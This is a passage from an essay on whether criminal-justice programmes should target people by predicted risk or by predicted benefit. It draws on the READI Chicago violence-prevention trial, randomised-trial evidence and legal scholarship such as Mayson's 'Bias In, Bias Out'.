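| Outreach referrals: times shot or killed | 13.0 | 7.4 | 0.08 |

The researchers had chosen their main measure in advance, an equal-weighted index of the three outcomes, and it showed no clear change. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that helped pay for the trial, therefore reports no significant effect on serious violent crime overall in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*. The results look better if shootings count for more than robberies. Bhatt and colleagues weighted each crime by its estimated cost to society and put the savings at $182,000 or more per participant, against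 a programme cost of about $52,000. That estimate depends heavily on a small number of shootings and on the dollar value assigned to a life, but it seems reasonable for a city to give a killing more weight than a robbery.

Bhatt and colleagues found that the drop in shootings and homicides that led to arrest came at weekends, when the men weren't at work, and participants described changing where they went and whom they saw. This looks more like rehabilitation than the mild incapacitation of keeping men busy with a job. However, the 20 months studied cover little more than the programme itself, so the trial has not yet shown that the change lasts. The researchers planned another analysis at 40 months.

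### What READI implies about risk as a guide

The algorithm predicted that the men it referred had, on average, a 14% chance of involvement in a violent gun crime within 18 months, compared with 9% for the men outreach workers referred. But the two groups were involved in gun violence at similar rates, so the outreach workers must have known things that were missing from the police records.

Only the outreach referrals clearly benefited. READI may also have helped the men referred by the algorithm, but just 37% of them started, compared with 78% of the outreach referrals. At that rate, 3 fewer arrests per 100 participants would appear as about 1 fewer per 100 offers, which is very hard to detect.

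Bhatt and colleagues then sorted the men by score within each referral route. Among outreach referrals, violence fell for those with above-median scores and hardly changed for the rest. Among the algorithm's referrals, there was no such fall even for those with high scores. Two men with the same score could therefore benefit quite differently from the programme, depending on how they were referred.

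Neither the outreach workers' screening for readiness to change nor attendance explains the pattern. The workers told interviewers that they screened for readiness, but three-quarters of their referrals had below-median scores or no score, and READI made no visible difference for those men, so the workers can't have been very good at spotting who would benefit. At every level of risk, outreach referrals were about 40 percentage points more likely to start, but those who started didn't consistently work more hours. They may have had better relationships with staff, but nobody measured this well.

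So in READI a high risk score seems to have been needed for a large benefit, but it wasn't enough. That fits the earlier invented example, in which a person's risk caps how much a programme can reduce it. A city might reasonably ask outreach workers for names and then use a risk score to decide whom to approach first. The evidence for this combination is thin. Bhatt and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the sample is too small to show that all the subgroups really differ, so the combination would need its own trial.

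In *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe 99 interviews with current and former participants that may help explain what worked. They point out that jobs alone didn't reduce violence in earlier studies, which suggests the therapy mattered. If so, a future tool might do better to predict who will respond to therapy than who needs a job.

### Risk against effect in other trials

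Few researchers have directly compared targeting help at the people most at risk with targeting it at those who would benefit most. Sharma and Wilder did so with data from five randomised trials, none of them in criminal justice: grants to poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, the people who were worst off without help benefited more on average, but people with similar risk varied widely in how much they gained.

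To test what good estimates of benefit could achieve, Sharma and Wilder gave their model partial information about the outcomes in advance. Targeting by estimated effect then did much better than targeting by risk. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data, and even when they gave more weight to gains for the worst-off people, which is a common reason for preferring to target by risk. But in most of the five trials, the recorded characteristics alone weren't enough to estimate individual effects accurately.

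In the Santa Clara trial, reminders cut warrants at the first court date by 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Suppose researchers split the clients in half, say into younger and older, and ask whether reminders help one half more. Each half's estimate rests on fewer people, and the difference between the estimates combines both errors, so its margin of error is twice as large, about 3.2 points. If reminders cut warrants by 3.5 points among the young and 1.5 among the old, researchers would probably miss that difference in a trial of 5,709 people. Reducing the margin to 1.6 points would take about 23,000 people for this one split.

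One compromise is to use the trial to estimate only how the effect varies with predicted risk. This requires much less data, because researchers are looking for differences along one scale instead of dozens. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) uses simulated trials to compare this approach with modelling effects directly. Effects predicted by logistic regression had larger errors for people at high or low risk than for people in the middle. This is a problem for criminal justice, where officials most want to know what would help people at high risk.

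For now, risk is a defensible fallback for deciding who gets help when there are no good estimates of who would benefit. But an agency that runs the same programme for thousands of people a year has little excuse for never finding out who benefits from it.

### Answering risk with support

The law professor Sandra Mayson would keep ordinary prediction and change what officials do with it. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), she argues that if police arrested black people more often in the past, any judge or computer that forecasts arrest accurately will rate them as riskier. Removing inputs or adjusting the scores only distorts the forecast. Banning algorithms leaves judges to make similar forecasts in their heads, where the disparity is harder to see.

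Mayson concludes that officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. A risk score would still be useful in what she calls "a system that supports the risky", because it would show where support is needed. She adds that officials should be clear about which risks matter, so that they don't treat a forecast of any arrest as a forecast of serious crime, and that a risk nobody can measure without racial distortion can't justify coercion.

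The main attraction of responding to a high score with help is that errors do less damage. A man who gets a high score by mistake may lose his job if he is detained, but he can turn down a job offer, as many of the men in READI did. The racial disparity in the scores remains, but it leads to more help for black neighbourhoods instead of more people in jail.

Her proposal resembles the risk principle in the Level of Service doctrine, and both depend on the assumption that high-risk people have more to gain from help. There is reasonable evidence that this is true on average. Most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder examined found larger effects among the people at greatest risk, and so did studies of therapy in Liberia and summer jobs in American cities that Bhatt and colleagues cite.

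Support can't replace restraint in every case, and Mayson doesn't say it can. READI's outreach workers sometimes needed months to find a man and win his trust. A judge who has good reason to think a defendant will shoot someone this week can't wait that long. But most people with high scores don't pose such an immediate threat, especially when "high risk" means a fair chance of any new arrest.

### Objections and replies

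Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote the study of Virginia's judges, reviewed about fifty years of randomised trials in criminal justice in a 2023 law review article, *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*. She concluded that most of the programmes had little lasting effect and that the successes seldom held up when researchers tried them elsewhere. She thinks people's circumstances tend to pull them back to where they were. If she is right, there isn't much benefit to predict, which casts doubt on Mayson's proposal as much as on targeting by effect.

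This seems to me to be the most serious objection, 

and READI's results don't answer it, because they stop at about the time the programme does. But some help doesn't have to last. A reminder has done its work once the person is in the courtroom. The objection also applies to prison, which on the evidence reviewed earlier mostly prevents crime while people are inside and changes little afterwards. If neither prison nor a programme has lasting effects, officials should compare what each prevents while it lasts and what each costs, including the cost to the person.

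A programme with an average effect of zero may still help some people and harm others, as defenders of targeting might point out. But this is also a tempting excuse for a failed trial, because anyone who divides the trial into enough subgroups will find one that improved by luck. Researchers should therefore name the subgroups in advance, as Bhatt and colleagues did with the referral routes, and then repeat the trial.

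Trials also require a control group, and some people object to withholding help for the sake of research. The objection has little force when there isn't enough help for everyone. READI had too few places for all the candidates, as the *READI Policy brief* explains, and a lottery was at least as fair as any other way of filling them. Men in the control group could still look for other services. A lottery for punishment is much harder to justify, so researchers studying detention and prison will mostly have to keep comparing the outcomes of people assigned to strict and lenient judges. This method estimates average effects for borderline cases but reveals little about individuals.

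In *Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, Laufer (2019) warns that estimates of who responds to treatment could be used against those who don't. A court might decide that some defendants are "beyond hope" and confine them, which would turn a tool for directing treatment into one for selective incapacitation. This fear is realistic, because scores built for treatment came to be used in sentencing in Wisconsin and parole in Louisiana. But such a label would almost never be justified. A trial of one programme shows nothing about how someone would respond to a different one, and current estimates are too rough to establish that any particular person can't be helped. A legislature could also allow officials to use the estimates only for offering services, though Louisiana's experience suggests that a later legislature might lift that restriction.

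A tool that predicts who benefits still needs an outcome to measure. This is often rearrest, which Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, call "a deceptively simple measure". Rearrest misses many crimes. In Chicago in 2016, police made an arrest in only 26% of homicides and 5% of non-fatal shootings. Low arrest rates make a programme's effects harder to detect, but they needn't bias the results of a randomised trial. Police should miss about the same share of crimes in both groups, unless the programme changes how likely people are to be caught.

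Uneven policing can still distort a rule for choosing whom to help. Suppose a programme prevents 10 offences per 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and police make arrests for 20% of offences in the first and 40% in the second. Arrests will fall by 2 per 100 people in the first and 4 in the second, so a tool built on arrests would send the programme to the second, although the programme works equally well in both. This is a milder mistake than jailing more people from the heavily policed neighbourhood, but the first neighbourhood would still lose help.

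Measuring other outcomes would reduce the problem. READI's researchers counted how often participants were shot, which depends much less on police decisions because Illinois requires health workers to report gunshot wounds. Grewal and colleagues also asked about work, education and parenting, which the trial had not measured. A programme that got a man a steady job and kept him alive would have helped him a great deal even if his chance of rearrest stayed the same, but a tool that predicted only rearrest would rank him among the people not worth helping.
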